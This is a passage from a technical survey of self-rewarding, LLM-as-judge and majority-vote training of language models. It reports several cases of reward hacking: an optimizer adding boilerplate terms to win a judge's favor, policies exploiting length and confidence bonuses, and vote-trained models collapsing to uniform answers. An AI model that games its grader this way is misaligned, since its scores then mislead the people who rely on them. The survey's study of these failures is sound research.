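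They could remove some of these biases with little computation. They averaged the reward model's internal activations over padded answers, subtracted the average over concise ones, and deleted the resulting direction from the activations before the model computed its reward. This shrank the length gap without hurting accuracy. Similar deletions worked for hedging and answer order. The method did not remove sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) or the sensitivity to writing style, apparently because no single direction captures them.

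A judge can also overrate answers that contain particular words. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a contract-review system in which one language model, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrote the prompt of another, the reviewer, to raise its score. A judge compared the reviewer's explanations with those of human experts. The judge gave heavy weight to certain stock terms, and the optimizer exploited this by adding an instruction to wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewer's precision in finding defects did not change.

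This is a clear case of reward exploitation, but it differs from a self-rewarding loop. The optimizer changed prompts rather than weights, and the judge and the reviewer came from the same model family but were not a single model in training. The evidence is also limited to one engineer's field report, with small test suites and single runs. Still, the search found the words that raised the judge's scores within a few rounds of prompt edits, without anyone directing it towards them. Training the weights gives an optimizer far more room to search.

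Wahi's judges also overrated tidy code. One gave a service that leaked memory in a busy loop 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while a human expert gave it 1.

### Why correcting length alone can backfire

DICE's penalty improved the model on the measures Chen and colleagues used, but a penalty of this kind can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose there is a third answer besides the two from the start, and it is short, confident and wrong. It deserves 3.4, but the judge adds 0.5 for confidence.

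| Answer | Deserved score | Judge's score | Judge's score after removing the length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and careful | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Long | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Short, confident and wrong | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The correction for length is perfect, but the winning answer is now worse than before. The judge was already giving a bonus for confidence, but that bonus didn't decide the outcome until the long answer lost its length advantage.

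Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, produced this effect in a real training run. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against a separate reward model, and subtracted a penalty proportional to the number of tokens. They tested three penalty strengths, including zero, with four random seeds each. The penalty shortened answers but also made them more confident. Accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, and did not change on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the shift.

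A simpler cause may also be at work alongside the proposed one. Phrases like "I'm not certain, but" add tokens, so a model under pressure to be brief might drop them first, even if its reward model did not favor confidence. Shorter answers also leave less room to work through a problem. Whatever the cause, a developer who measured only length would have considered the correction a success.

Lamparth and colleagues argue that this blind spot is built into the usual way of checking a correction. A typical method fits the reward as a weighted sum of features such as length and confidence, plus a remainder, on a fixed set of answers. It then subtracts the length part:

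$$R'(y) = R(y) - g_{\text{length}}\,\phi_{\text{length}}(y)$$

where φ_length is the feature and g_length its fitted weight. If the developer fits the weights again on the same answers, the weight on length is exactly zero, so the check always passes. The trained policy, however, writes different answers, on which the features are correlated differently and the weights come out different too.

They prove that no score computed on the fixed set can distinguish a real repair from a bias that has moved to another feature or been overcorrected, even if the developer knows the true reward for every answer in the set. Scoring answers from the trained policy while also tracking the other features does distinguish them. They recommend reporting length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. Of 30 published methods for reducing such biases, they found none with enough reported results to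 show that a bias had gone and not just moved.

DICE is less vulnerable than most because it resets its penalty each round using the current model's own answers. But it balances only length, and the win rates that support it would not necessarily show whether the model had become overconfident.

The form of the penalty matters as well. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, describe an unreleased experiment at the Indian company Gnani.AI in which a policy was trained against a separate judge. The penalty applied to the length of the model's reasoning, which the judge did not see. Rewarding the shortest reasoning drove its length to zero. A penalty on both sides of a target length cut reasoning by 60% and lowered the model's score on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, by more than 25 points. They settled on a one-sided penalty, which gave the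 policy no target length.

### Whether the longer answers are simply better

One objection to much of this evidence is that a longer answer may deserve its higher score. A legal question often raises several issues, and an answer that covers five of them is more useful than one that covers two. On PRBench, the outside judges scored most of the finance runs at about 0.45, up from 0.23 before training, while the answers doubled in length. The failure of DICE's doubled penalty and the lost AIME points are also consistent with this objection, since shortening an answer can remove content.

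So the important question about each study is whether it could have detected the difference between useful detail and padding.

| Study | Did the model being optimized also do the grading? | Can it tell useful detail from padding? |
|---|---|---|
| *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* | Yes, with no training of weights | Partly: human scores show a gap but not its cause |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, through the implicit reward or a judging prompt | No: GPT-4 Turbo's votes, adjusted for length |
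| Plesner and colleagues | In one run (Qwen3 8B); otherwise a separate judge | No |
| Fein and colleagues | No, separate reward models | Yes, for maths with known answers |
| Lamparth and colleagues | No, separate reward model | Partly: factual accuracy is an outside check |
| Wahi | No, a judge from the same model family; prompts only | Yes, for stock phrases: precision stayed flat |
| Raj and colleagues | No, separate judge | Partly: maths scores show the cost of cutting |

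The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if length did not affect GPT-4 Turbo's judgments. The adjustment removes credit for useful length as well as for padding, so a model that improved by covering more ground would lose some of its gain. Chen and colleagues' evidence for exploitation is still fairly good, because the unpenalised model gained much more on one measure than on the other, but it doesn't show whether any particular answer was padded.

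Plesner and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether the extra text is useful elaboration, verbosity or reward exploitation. I doubt that all of it was useful, because an answer that runs into the length cap loses its ending. In the finance run, 96% of answers were cut off this way, and the final score was 0.38, below most of the others.

Fein and colleagues have the best reply to the objection. Their padded answers contain the same solution as the concise ones, so a judge that changes its verdict after padding is responding to the padding. But they tested reward models that were not grading themselves. Nobody in these studies ran the same test on a self-judge after each round of training. That test would need only a few hundred maths problems and would show directly whether the 0.5 in the opening example grows, shrinks or stays the same.

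## Attempts to keep the judge sound over many rounds (2024–2026)

Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding rounds contained no examples of judging, so any improvement in the judge was a side effect. Researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University thought this omission would make the gains level off quickly or let the model overfit its own reward, so in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (July 2024) they tried to train the judge as well.

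### Training the judge on its own judgments

In Meta-Rewarding, one model writes answers as the actor, scores them as the judge, and, as the meta-judge, compares two judgments of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned it on Yuan and colleagues' judging seed data, and ran four rounds with 5,000 prompts each.

1. The model writes seven answers to each prompt and scores each answer 11 times on the five-point additive scale. The average is the answer's score.
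2. Two of the seven answers become a preference pair for answering.
3. For judging, the method takes the answer whose 11 scores vary most, because the judge is least certain there.
4. The meta-judge compares the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders.
5. An Elo calculation, best known from chess ratings, turns the wins and losses into one rating per judgment. The highest- and lowest-rated judgments become a preference pair for judging.
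6. DPO trains the model on both kinds of pair.

The Elo step also corrects for position bias. If the meta-judge picks the first judgment 70% of the time, a win from first position counts for 0.3 and a win from second position counts for 0.7.

Step 2 includes a rule against length. Let S_max and S_min be the best and worst scores among the seven answers. The winner is the shortest answer that scores at least

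$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\,S_{\min}$$

and the loser is the longest answer in the matching band at the bottom. If the scores run from 3.8 to 4.6 and ρ is 0.4, any answer above 4.28 can win, so a short answer with 4.3 beats a long one with 4.6. With ρ = 0 the rule has no effect. The researchers raised ρ from 0 in the first round to 0.4 in the fourth.

The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 25.5% before the first round to 39.4% after the fourth, while average answer length went only from 1,943 to 2,003 characters. But a control run that kept a length rule and dropped the judge training reached 35.5%, so about ten of the fourteen points came without the meta-judge. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, the final scores were 29.1% with judge training and 27.3% without it, and the confidence intervals overlap.

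Only the first two rounds trained the judge, and the last two used only pairs of answers. By the second round the meta-judge had become badly biased. When two judgments gave different scores, it preferred the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When they gave the same score, it picked the one in first position 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second. The preference pairs for judging therefore taught the judge little except to give higher scores. On a fixed set of answers from the original Llama model, its average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7.

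The meta-judge has the same weights as the judge, so it can introduce a bias into the judge's training data as easily as the judge can introduce one into the actor's, which was the problem in the first self-rewarding loop.

### What judge drift is and how to measure it

Judge drift is a change over rounds in what a self-judge rewards, away from what people or a reference would reward. Rising scores alone do not establish it. If the judge added 0.6 to every score, the best and worst of seven answers would stay the same, and so would the preference pairs. The rise to 4.7 matters mainly because the scale ends at 5. As scores approach the maximum, the judge has less room to tell answers apart. "Meta-Rewarding Language Models" lists this as a limitation.

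To measure drift, a developer needs something that does not change along with the judge. There are three main options.

To check whether the judge still agrees with people, developers have people rank a fixed set of answers once, then count after each round how often the judge orders pairs of those answers the same way. Human rankings are the right target, but the fixed answers may look nothing like the ones the current model writes.

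One check measures the self-judge's agreement with a frozen model, such as a particular version of GPT-4, rather than with human raters. The frozen model can cheaply label new answers in every round, but it may share the self-judge's biases.

**The gap between reward and truth.** Where a program or an answer key can check correctness, the developer compares the average reward for the model's current answers with the share that are correct:

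$$G_t = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[r_t(y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[R(y)\big]$$

Here π_t is the policy in round t, r_t is the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If G_t grows, the policy is gaining reward faster than correctness. G_t is the only one of the three that measures reward exploitation directly, but it needs tasks with known answers. Errors can also cancel out in G_t, for example when the judge overrates wrong answers and underrates correct ones.

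*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports the first two measures after each round.

| Judge's agreement with | Judge training | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, on human-written answers | yes | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| People, on human-written answers | no | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4, on pairs that GPT-4 ranked consistently | yes | 51.5% | 56.5% | 55.1% | 58.6% | 57.4% |
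| GPT-4, on pairs that GPT-4 ranked consistently | no | 51.5% | 56.5% | 52.7% | 55.7% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4, on the judge's own best and worst picks | yes | 61.7% | 60.1% | 61.6% | 63.4% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4, on the judge's own best and worst picks | no | 61.7% | 55.2% | 54.9% | 61.1% | 64.4% |

The judge's agreement with people peaked in the second round and then fell back to its starting level. The researchers suggest this happened because the model's answers had become less like the human-written ones in the test. But these numbers are noisy. The human test had 580 answers to 190 prompts, so the fall after the second round amounts to perhaps 20 pairs. GPT-4 ranked only 170 pairs consistently, and the advantage from judge training in the last round was about eight of those pairs. On the judge's own picks, the untrained judge had caught up by the fourth round.

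The data show neither a collapse of the judge nor a lasting improvement. They also don't cover the most relevant case, in which the judge grades answers from the model in its current round, because the answers in both GPT-4 tests came from the original Llama model.

### Pairs that are too close to call

Other repairs leave the judge unchanged and adjust how much the model learns from the judge's labels. Wang and colleagues developed CREAM for small models that use a judging prompt poorly. It replaces the prompt with the same kind of implicit reward as DICE, measured against the initial model. It then checks whether the previous round's model would have ranked the answers the same way. If two answers are about equally good, successive models should often rank them differently.

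The comparison uses Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings match. Each round, the current model and the previous one both rank five answers to each prompt. For every pair of answers, the two models either agree on the order or don't, and τ is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, so it runs from −1 to 1. CREAM averages (τ + 1)/2 over all prompts to get a consistency rate C, and then trains on a softened DPO loss:

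$$\mathcal{L} = -C\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-C)\log\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \Delta = s(y_w) - s(y_l)$$

The first term is ordinary DPO, and the second is DPO with the labels swapped. Widening the gap Δ between winner and loser always lowers the ordinary DPO loss. The softened loss is smallest at σ(Δ) = C, so with C = 0.73 training stops widening the gap once Δ reaches about 1. At C = 0.5 the pairs teach no preference, and below 0.5 training favors the loser.

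Wang and colleagues compared this method with plain self-rewarding, with the same softening set to a hand-tuned constant, and with an outside reward model that also had access to the benchmark labels. The figures are average accuracy on five question-answering and maths benchmarks after two self-rewarding rounds.

| Model | Before | Plain loop | Constant softening | CREAM | Outside reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
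| Llama 3, about 7 billion parameters | 80.2% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 83.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 2, about 7 billion parameters | 49.4% | 40.1% | 50.0% | 50.5% | 59.4% |

The plain loop lowered Llama 2's score by more than nine points, and CREAM prevented that drop. A constant worked nearly as well for Llama 2, so the benefit came mostly from trusting every label less. CREAM raised the starting score by only about one point, while the outside reward raised it by ten. The loop had little useful information of its own to amplify for the weaker model.

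The argument for CREAM is about pairs of similar quality, but the algorithm uses a single average, C, for the whole round. It therefore softens the preference in a pair with an obvious winner as much as in a near-tie.

A more basic limit is that consistency does not imply accuracy. CREAM can filter out random disagreement between rounds, but it can't detect a stable bias. If the judge prefers longer answers in both rounds, for example, the two rankings agree and C is high. Under CREAM, the consistency rate between successive Llama 3 models rose from 0.73 to 0.92, but the judge still ranked no more than 70% of test pairs correctly.

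Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a different team, gave another account of what near-ties do. They ran the plain loop on Llama 3.1 8B and had an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, score the winning and losing answers. The gap between the two scores shrank ninefold over the rounds, and the model's internal representations of the two answers grew more alike. They then looked at the gradient of the DPO loss, which sets the direction and size of each update:

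$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the update that would make the winner more probable and the one that would make the loser more probable. Its size is provably at most a constant times the distance between the two representations. If the representations converge while the constant stays bounded, the gradient goes to zero and learning stops.

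In the paper's own experiment, the plain loop was still improving, and its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 11.0% to 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% over four rounds. The convergence seems real, but the paper calls the result "collapse", which describes a limit that the loop had not reached.

The two accounts also disagree about the effect of near-ties. In the CREAM account, a near-tie teaches the model a false distinction, while in this one it teaches the model almost nothing. Both may be right, since common optimizers such as Adam rescale small gradients. If every pair in a batch is a near-tie, the updates can still be fairly large, with their direction set mostly by the judge's noise and bias.

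Temporal Self-Rewarding keeps the winning and losing answers distinct by drawing them from models at different stages of training. The initial model and the current model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen. The current model's highest-scoring answer becomes the winner, and the lowest-scoring answer from either model becomes the loser. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the current model scores one of these above the winner, that answer replaces the winner. DPO then starts again from the current model with the updated pairs.

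Two such rounds took about as much compute as four plain ones and raised the AlpacaEval win rate to 29.4%. The length-controlled win rate rose to 27.9%, compared with 19.9% for the plain loop. Most of the gain came from the old losing answers, since four rounds using those alone reached a win rate of 29.1%, or 25.7% with length control.

The method gives the judge easier comparisons without making it a better judge. Replacing that judge with a strong 13-billion-parameter outside judge improved both the plain loop and the temporal one. The method probably also makes answers longer. On AlpacaEval, the initial model's answers averaged 1,324 characters and the plain loop's final answers 1,882, so pairs that often use the initial model's answers as losers should teach the model to write more. The temporal method's final answers averaged 2,063.

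### Asking the judge narrower questions

A five-point score for a whole answer is vague, especially in mathematics, where the first self-rewarding models had gotten worse. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the judge compare single steps of a solution. The model writes six candidates for the next step and judges each against the other five. The candidate with the most wins is added to the solution, and the best and worst candidates become a preference pair. If all six tie, the method discards the previous step and redoes it. DPO then trains the model on these pairs.

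The seed data for this judge relied heavily on outside models. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate grader on PRM800K, a public set of labelled reasoning steps, and used it to find good and bad steps. They then had OpenAI's o1 compare those steps, and kept a comparison only if o1's verdict was the same whichever step came first and matched the grader's. That left about 4,200 training examples.

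Researchers trained 7- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen maths models for three self-rewarding rounds. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 51.3% to 55.7% for the smaller model and from 55.9% to 60.6% for the larger. By comparison, the larger model's accuracy under whole-answer self-rewarding rose from 57.1% to 58.7%, then fell to 55.8%.

This result is less firm than the averages suggest, because they weight every benchmark equally, including AIME, with 30 problems, and an AMC competition set that seems to have 40. About four-fifths of the larger model's gain comes from these two sets, where it solved eight more problems. The decline under whole-answer judging comes from seven problems on the same two sets. On MATH, a much bigger benchmark, step-wise training raised the larger model from 75.6% to 76.6% and the smaller one from 69.5% to 73.3%. Zhang and colleagues also report that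 the model's judging improved over the rounds, but o1 and the grader labelled the held-out judging examples, so the improvement is in agreement with a fixed reference, not with people.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, asked the judge an even narrower question, whether the final answer is correct, and took the reward from the judge's probability instead of a written score. The judge was a separate, frozen model of about 27 billion parameters built by their company, FuturixAI. It graded a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model during 100 steps of GRPO on maths problems. The study matters here because they logged whether each of the policy's 25,600 answers was correct, which let them track the gap between reward and correctness throughout training. The judge never saw the answer key.

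They wanted the reward to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers with a reward of 0.8 should be correct. The judge reads the question with the options in both orders, and the two probabilities are averaged to cancel position bias. A correction with two parameters then adjusts the average p:

$$r = \sigma\big(a\cdot\operatorname{logit}(p) + b\big)$$

They fitted a and b once, on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, and froze them at a = 1.04 and b = −0.56, which turns a raw probability of 0.8 into a reward of about 0.71. For comparison, they also trained with the ordinary next-token probabilities of the judge's base model, averaged the same way and corrected with a separate fit on the same answers.

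| During 100 steps of training | FuturixAI's judge | Same base model, ordinary next-token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Calibration error (0 is perfect) | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Ranks the only correct answer of eight first | 59.3% | 52.3% |
| Accuracy afterwards on 500 held-out problems | 76.8% | 75.5% |

Calibration error is the average difference between reward and accuracy across ten bins of answers, grouped by reward. Held-out accuracy was 72.2% before training, 72.8% after training on random rewards, and 76.9% after training on the answer key. Training with FuturixAI's judge worked as well as training on the key. Its 1.3-point lead over the comparison judge is within the noise, so the experiment shows that its rewards were better calibrated but leaves open whether this produced a better model.

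The answer-key run also provides a control that most studies of answer length lack. Answers grew from 837 tokens to 1,056 under FuturixAI's judge and to 1,049 under the answer key, so the growth alone doesn't show that the model was exploiting the judge. On these problems, answers got longer at least partly because the model learned to solve them.

The judge did worse on hard problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed, the average reward was 0.28 but only 17% of the answers were correct. They attribute this to fitting the correction on answers of mixed difficulty, and suggest refitting it on about a hundred labelled hard answers, which they have not tested. A system that generates its own training tasks and selects for difficulty would make the same error more likely.

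The judge's weights were frozen, so only the policy's answers changed, moving away from those familiar to the judge. The run was also short and used one random seed. The result is evidence that a strong fixed judge can stay close to the truth through 100 steps of training a small model in maths. The study did not test whether a model's own judgments would stay calibrated while training changed both the judge and the answers.

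### What the convergence theorem guarantees

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* approaches the question of stability mathematically. It offers a guarantee for a loop that runs for T rounds, with n pairs of answers per round, in which the reward is the current model's own log-probability, r_t(y) = log π_t(y | x). The update is a form of DPO that fits the size of the reward difference between two answers as well as its sign. Setting that loss to zero gives the ideal next model:

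$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Each round raises the probabilities to a power above 1 and rescales them, which makes likely answers more likely. For example, if a model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4, and β = 0.5, the power is 3. A's probability then rises to 0.77 after one round and 0.97 after two.

The theorem bounds how often the final model lacks confidence in its own favorite answer. Write y*_t for the answer that the round-t model finds most likely. Then, with high probability and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

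$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{F + K_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}, \qquad F = c^{-1/2}, \qquad K_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

The left side is the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favorite answer a probability of at most 1 − δ. The number κ₀ measures how unsure the starting model is. It is the average of 1/π₀(y*₀ | x) over prompts, so it equals 100 if the favorite answer always has a probability of 0.01. The term F does not depend on the number of rounds, while K_T shrinks exponentially with it, which the researchers interpret as the loop overcoming a poor start.

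The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- the class of models in training contains the ideal updated model (realizability);
- on every prompt and in every round, the favorite answer has a probability of at least c, which is above zero;
- the log-probability of the favorite exceeds that of the runner-up by at least γ, again on every prompt and in every round;
- β is no larger than about 1/√n, so each update sharpens the model strongly.

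The second assumption undercuts the claim about poor starts. Since c is a minimum over all rounds, including the starting model, κ₀ is at most 1/c. K_T is therefore at most F, and running more rounds can at most halve the bound. The researchers may have meant c to cover only the later rounds. That would restore the exponential gain, but the theorem would then assume much of what it is supposed to explain, which is that the models are reasonably confident after the first update.

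The bound is also of little use for long answers. If a model's most likely answer is 100 tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. With 5,000 pairs per round, and γ and δ both set to 1, the right side is then about 2.7, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

The theorem's most important limit is that it doesn't address correctness. In the example above, the loop raises A to 0.97 whether A or B is the right answer. The theorem guarantees that the model settles on an answer, but this is an improvement only if the model's most likely answer is usually good before the loop starts.

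Even the theorem's guarantee of settling does not carry over to the prompted judges in Yuan and colleagues' loop and in Meta-Rewarding, because a judge's preferences can change between rounds in ways that the model's log-probabilities do not determine. CREAM's implicit reward is closer to the theorem but still differs because it is a ratio to the initial model. Each extra token lowers an answer's log-probability but tends to raise the ratio for answers the current model writes, so log-probability can favor shorter answers while the ratio favors longer ones. The theorem best fits a loop that rewards the answer the model already tends to give.

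## Agreement among a model's own answers as the reward (2025)

In 2025 several groups of researchers replaced the judge with a reward for agreement among a model's own answers. This works for questions with a short final answer, such as a number. The model attempts a question many times, a program extracts the final answer from each attempt, and the reward depends on how many attempts gave the same answer. Longer or more polished responses earn no extra reward because only the final answer counts. But the reward still comes entirely from the model's own output, so it favors the answers the model already tends to give.

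### Counting votes and measuring confidence

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides such rewards into those that compare a model's attempts with each other and those that measure how sure the model was while writing a single attempt.

| Reward | Score for one attempt |
|---|---|
| Majority-vote label | 1 if its final answer is the most common among the attempts, otherwise 0 |
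| Self-consistency reward | the share of attempts that reach the same answer |
| Self-certainty | how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform (KL divergence), averaged over tokens |
| Token entropy | minus the entropy of the next-token probabilities, averaged over tokens |
| Average log-probability | the logarithm of the attempt's probability, divided by its number of tokens |
| Probability | the probability of the whole attempt |

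The last four are confidence rewards. They need no final answer to compare, but they can reward features of the text unrelated to the solution. Raw probability favors short attempts. Averaging over tokens removes that advantage, but the model can then raise its score by repeating predictable phrases. Both effects appeared in training by He and colleagues.

### Ten wrong attempts against six right ones

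Suppose a model attempts a question 16 times, giving the same wrong answer ten times and the right answer six times. The self-consistency reward is 10/16 = 0.625 for each wrong attempt and 6/16 = 0.375 for each right one. The 16 rewards have a mean of 0.531 and a standard deviation of 0.121, which give the GRPO advantages in the table.

| Source of the reward | Reward, wrong attempts | Reward, right attempts | Advantage, wrong | Advantage, right |
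|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts | 0.625 | 0.375 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Majority-vote label | 1 | 0 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Answer key | 0 | 1 | −0.77 | +1.29 |

The update makes the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely, whereas rewards from an answer key would do the opposite. The first two rows give the same result because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between the rewards.

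The two rewards differ when the attempts give more than two distinct answers. Suppose seven of 16 attempts share a wrong answer, five are right and the other four each give a different answer. The majority-vote label gives the right attempts an advantage of −0.88. The self-consistency reward gives them +0.05, because five matching attempts is slightly above the average, but it still gives the shared wrong answer the largest advantage, +0.89. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority voting for discarding information about minority answers.

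Repeating the update strengthens the lead, much as in the convergence theorem. Let p be the probability of the majority answer. If training ran to the optimum under a KL penalty of weight β, measured from the current model, p would become

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

With β = 1, an answer's probability rises from 0.625 to 0.82, then 0.92, then 0.97. He et al. prove that the model converges on its initial majority answer, assuming the majority never changes and each update raises its probability. Real training takes a single step towards each optimum, so it moves more slowly. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about majority voting and calls the result reward hacking when the favored answer is wrong.

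### When the most common answer is usually right

The same arithmetic helps the model if the ten matching attempts are the correct ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse questions with two possible answers. Let ρ be the chance that one attempt is right and m the number of attempts, which is odd. For any γ above zero,

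$$\rho \ge \tfrac12+\gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr[\text{vote wrong}] \le e^{-2m\gamma^2}, \qquad \rho \le \tfrac12-\gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr[\text{vote wrong}] \ge 1-e^{-2m\gamma^2}$$

If each attempt is right 60% of the time, a vote among 15 attempts is right about 79% of the time and a vote among 63 about 95%. If each attempt is right 40% of the time, those figures fall to 21% and 5%. Adding attempts makes the vote more likely to return the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

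When many answers are possible, the right one can win with only a quarter of the votes if the wrong attempts are spread widely, as is common in maths. The rule therefore helps on a set of questions when the model's most common answer is usually right, and the share of questions where that answer is wrong sets a minimum error rate.

Wang and colleagues' fix makes the model learn more cautiously from questions with split votes. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. It does not help with questions the model consistently gets wrong, because without outside information a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one.

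### TTRL

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, was the first full example of training on votes. It trained models on the benchmark questions themselves, without the answers. For each question, the model made 64 attempts, and a majority vote among them set the label. GRPO then trained the model on 32 of those attempts using that label.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Training on one benchmark also raised scores on the others, so the model was not just memorising its own answers.

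Part of the gain probably came from the model learning to finish its answers within the token limit. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter version solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, a smaller share than at the middle level (36.3%), and its attempts at the easy ones averaged 2,339 tokens under a cap of 3,072. After training, its attempts at them averaged 624 tokens, and 71.2% were right. An attempt cut off at the cap gives no usable answer, and training on votes can correct this without improving the model's mathematics.

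Zuo and colleagues also asked why training worked on AIME, where the majority answer was right only 37% of the time at the start. They point out that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct. When the majority answer is wrong, an attempt with a different wrong answer still gets the correct reward of 0, which they call a "Lucky Hit".

This figure offers limited reassurance, because most rewards can be accurate while training reinforces only a wrong answer. Suppose 3 of 16 attempts share a wrong answer, 1 is right and 12 are wrong in other ways. The label is wrong, but 12 of the 16 rewards are correct. The three matching attempts each get an advantage of +2.08, and the other 13, including the right one, each get −0.48.

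### Why wrong votes can still push in the right direction

After training, the 7-billion-parameter model's single attempts scored well above the 66.4% that the starting model had reached on MATH-500 by majority vote over 64 attempts. If votes only strengthened each question's most common answer, the trained model should not have beaten that vote. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue that this happened because questions do not train separately. Each update sums the gradients from a whole batch of questions and changes weights that all of them share.

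The researchers stored the gradient of every attempt for five models, then used the same attempts to compute one update with majority votes as the reward and another with an answer key. After correcting for noise, the two updates pointed in nearly the same direction for all five models. A question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, and the vote-based update still improved expected accuracy on 82% of them.

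On this account, the harm depends on whether the errors resemble each other. Wrong majority answers to unrelated questions push the weights in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. To test this, Wilson and colleagues corrupted the answer key's rewards in two ways and measured the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, where 1 means the same direction. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule based on answer length reduced it to 0.29, and flipping 31% by that rule made the update point slightly away from the correct one. A judge's length bias also affects every question in the same way, so it should do similar damage.

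Wilson and colleagues trained one model and report results up to step 20, so the evidence covers only the start of training. On MATH-500, the accuracy of the model's majority vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote rewards and to 84.5% with the answer key. The vote reward also exceeded actual accuracy, and the gap grew from 0.09 to 0.15. The two runs therefore ended with different accuracy despite the agreement between their updates at each step, and longer runs have ended much worse.

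### Where training collapsed

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained with majority voting for longer and on larger sets of questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 16 questions per step with 32 attempts per question, rewarding attempts that agreed with the majority answer. They used RLOO, an algorithm that resembles GRPO but compares each attempt with the average of the others. The three training sets were 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 from past AIME competitions, and DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems. They tested the model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, none of which it had trained on.

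Peak accuracy was roughly double the starting accuracy on all three datasets, and on MATH and AIME it was about the same as with an answer key. On DAPO, accuracy rose as fast as with an answer key until somewhere between steps 400 and 600, about halfway through the first pass over the data, and then fell sharply. The vote-trained model peaked at about 75% of the accuracy eventually reached with the key, which kept improving throughout training. Training on MATH also collapsed, but only after more than two passes.

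By step 1,200 the model answered 1 to every question, with some unrelated text around it. When asked how many perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5, the model worked through the problem in steps before training, but afterwards it wrote the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1.

This is the best possible policy under the reward, because identical answers to a question always agree. Every advantage is then zero, so the reward gives no signal that could lead the model back. The agreement reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped as accuracy fell.

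*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) documents a similar collapse in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. At step 846, the model answered 0 to both a question about a sugar solution and one about a spinning wheel. Its working still contained both correct results, so it could still solve the problems but had stopped reporting the solutions.

The collapse also fits Wilson and colleagues' account of errors, in which wrong answers to different questions cancel as long as they have nothing in common. Answering "1" to every question repeats the same error, so the errors don't cancel. The team's runs were too short to show whether the collapse begins this way.

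### Whether the starting model's confidence tracks correctness

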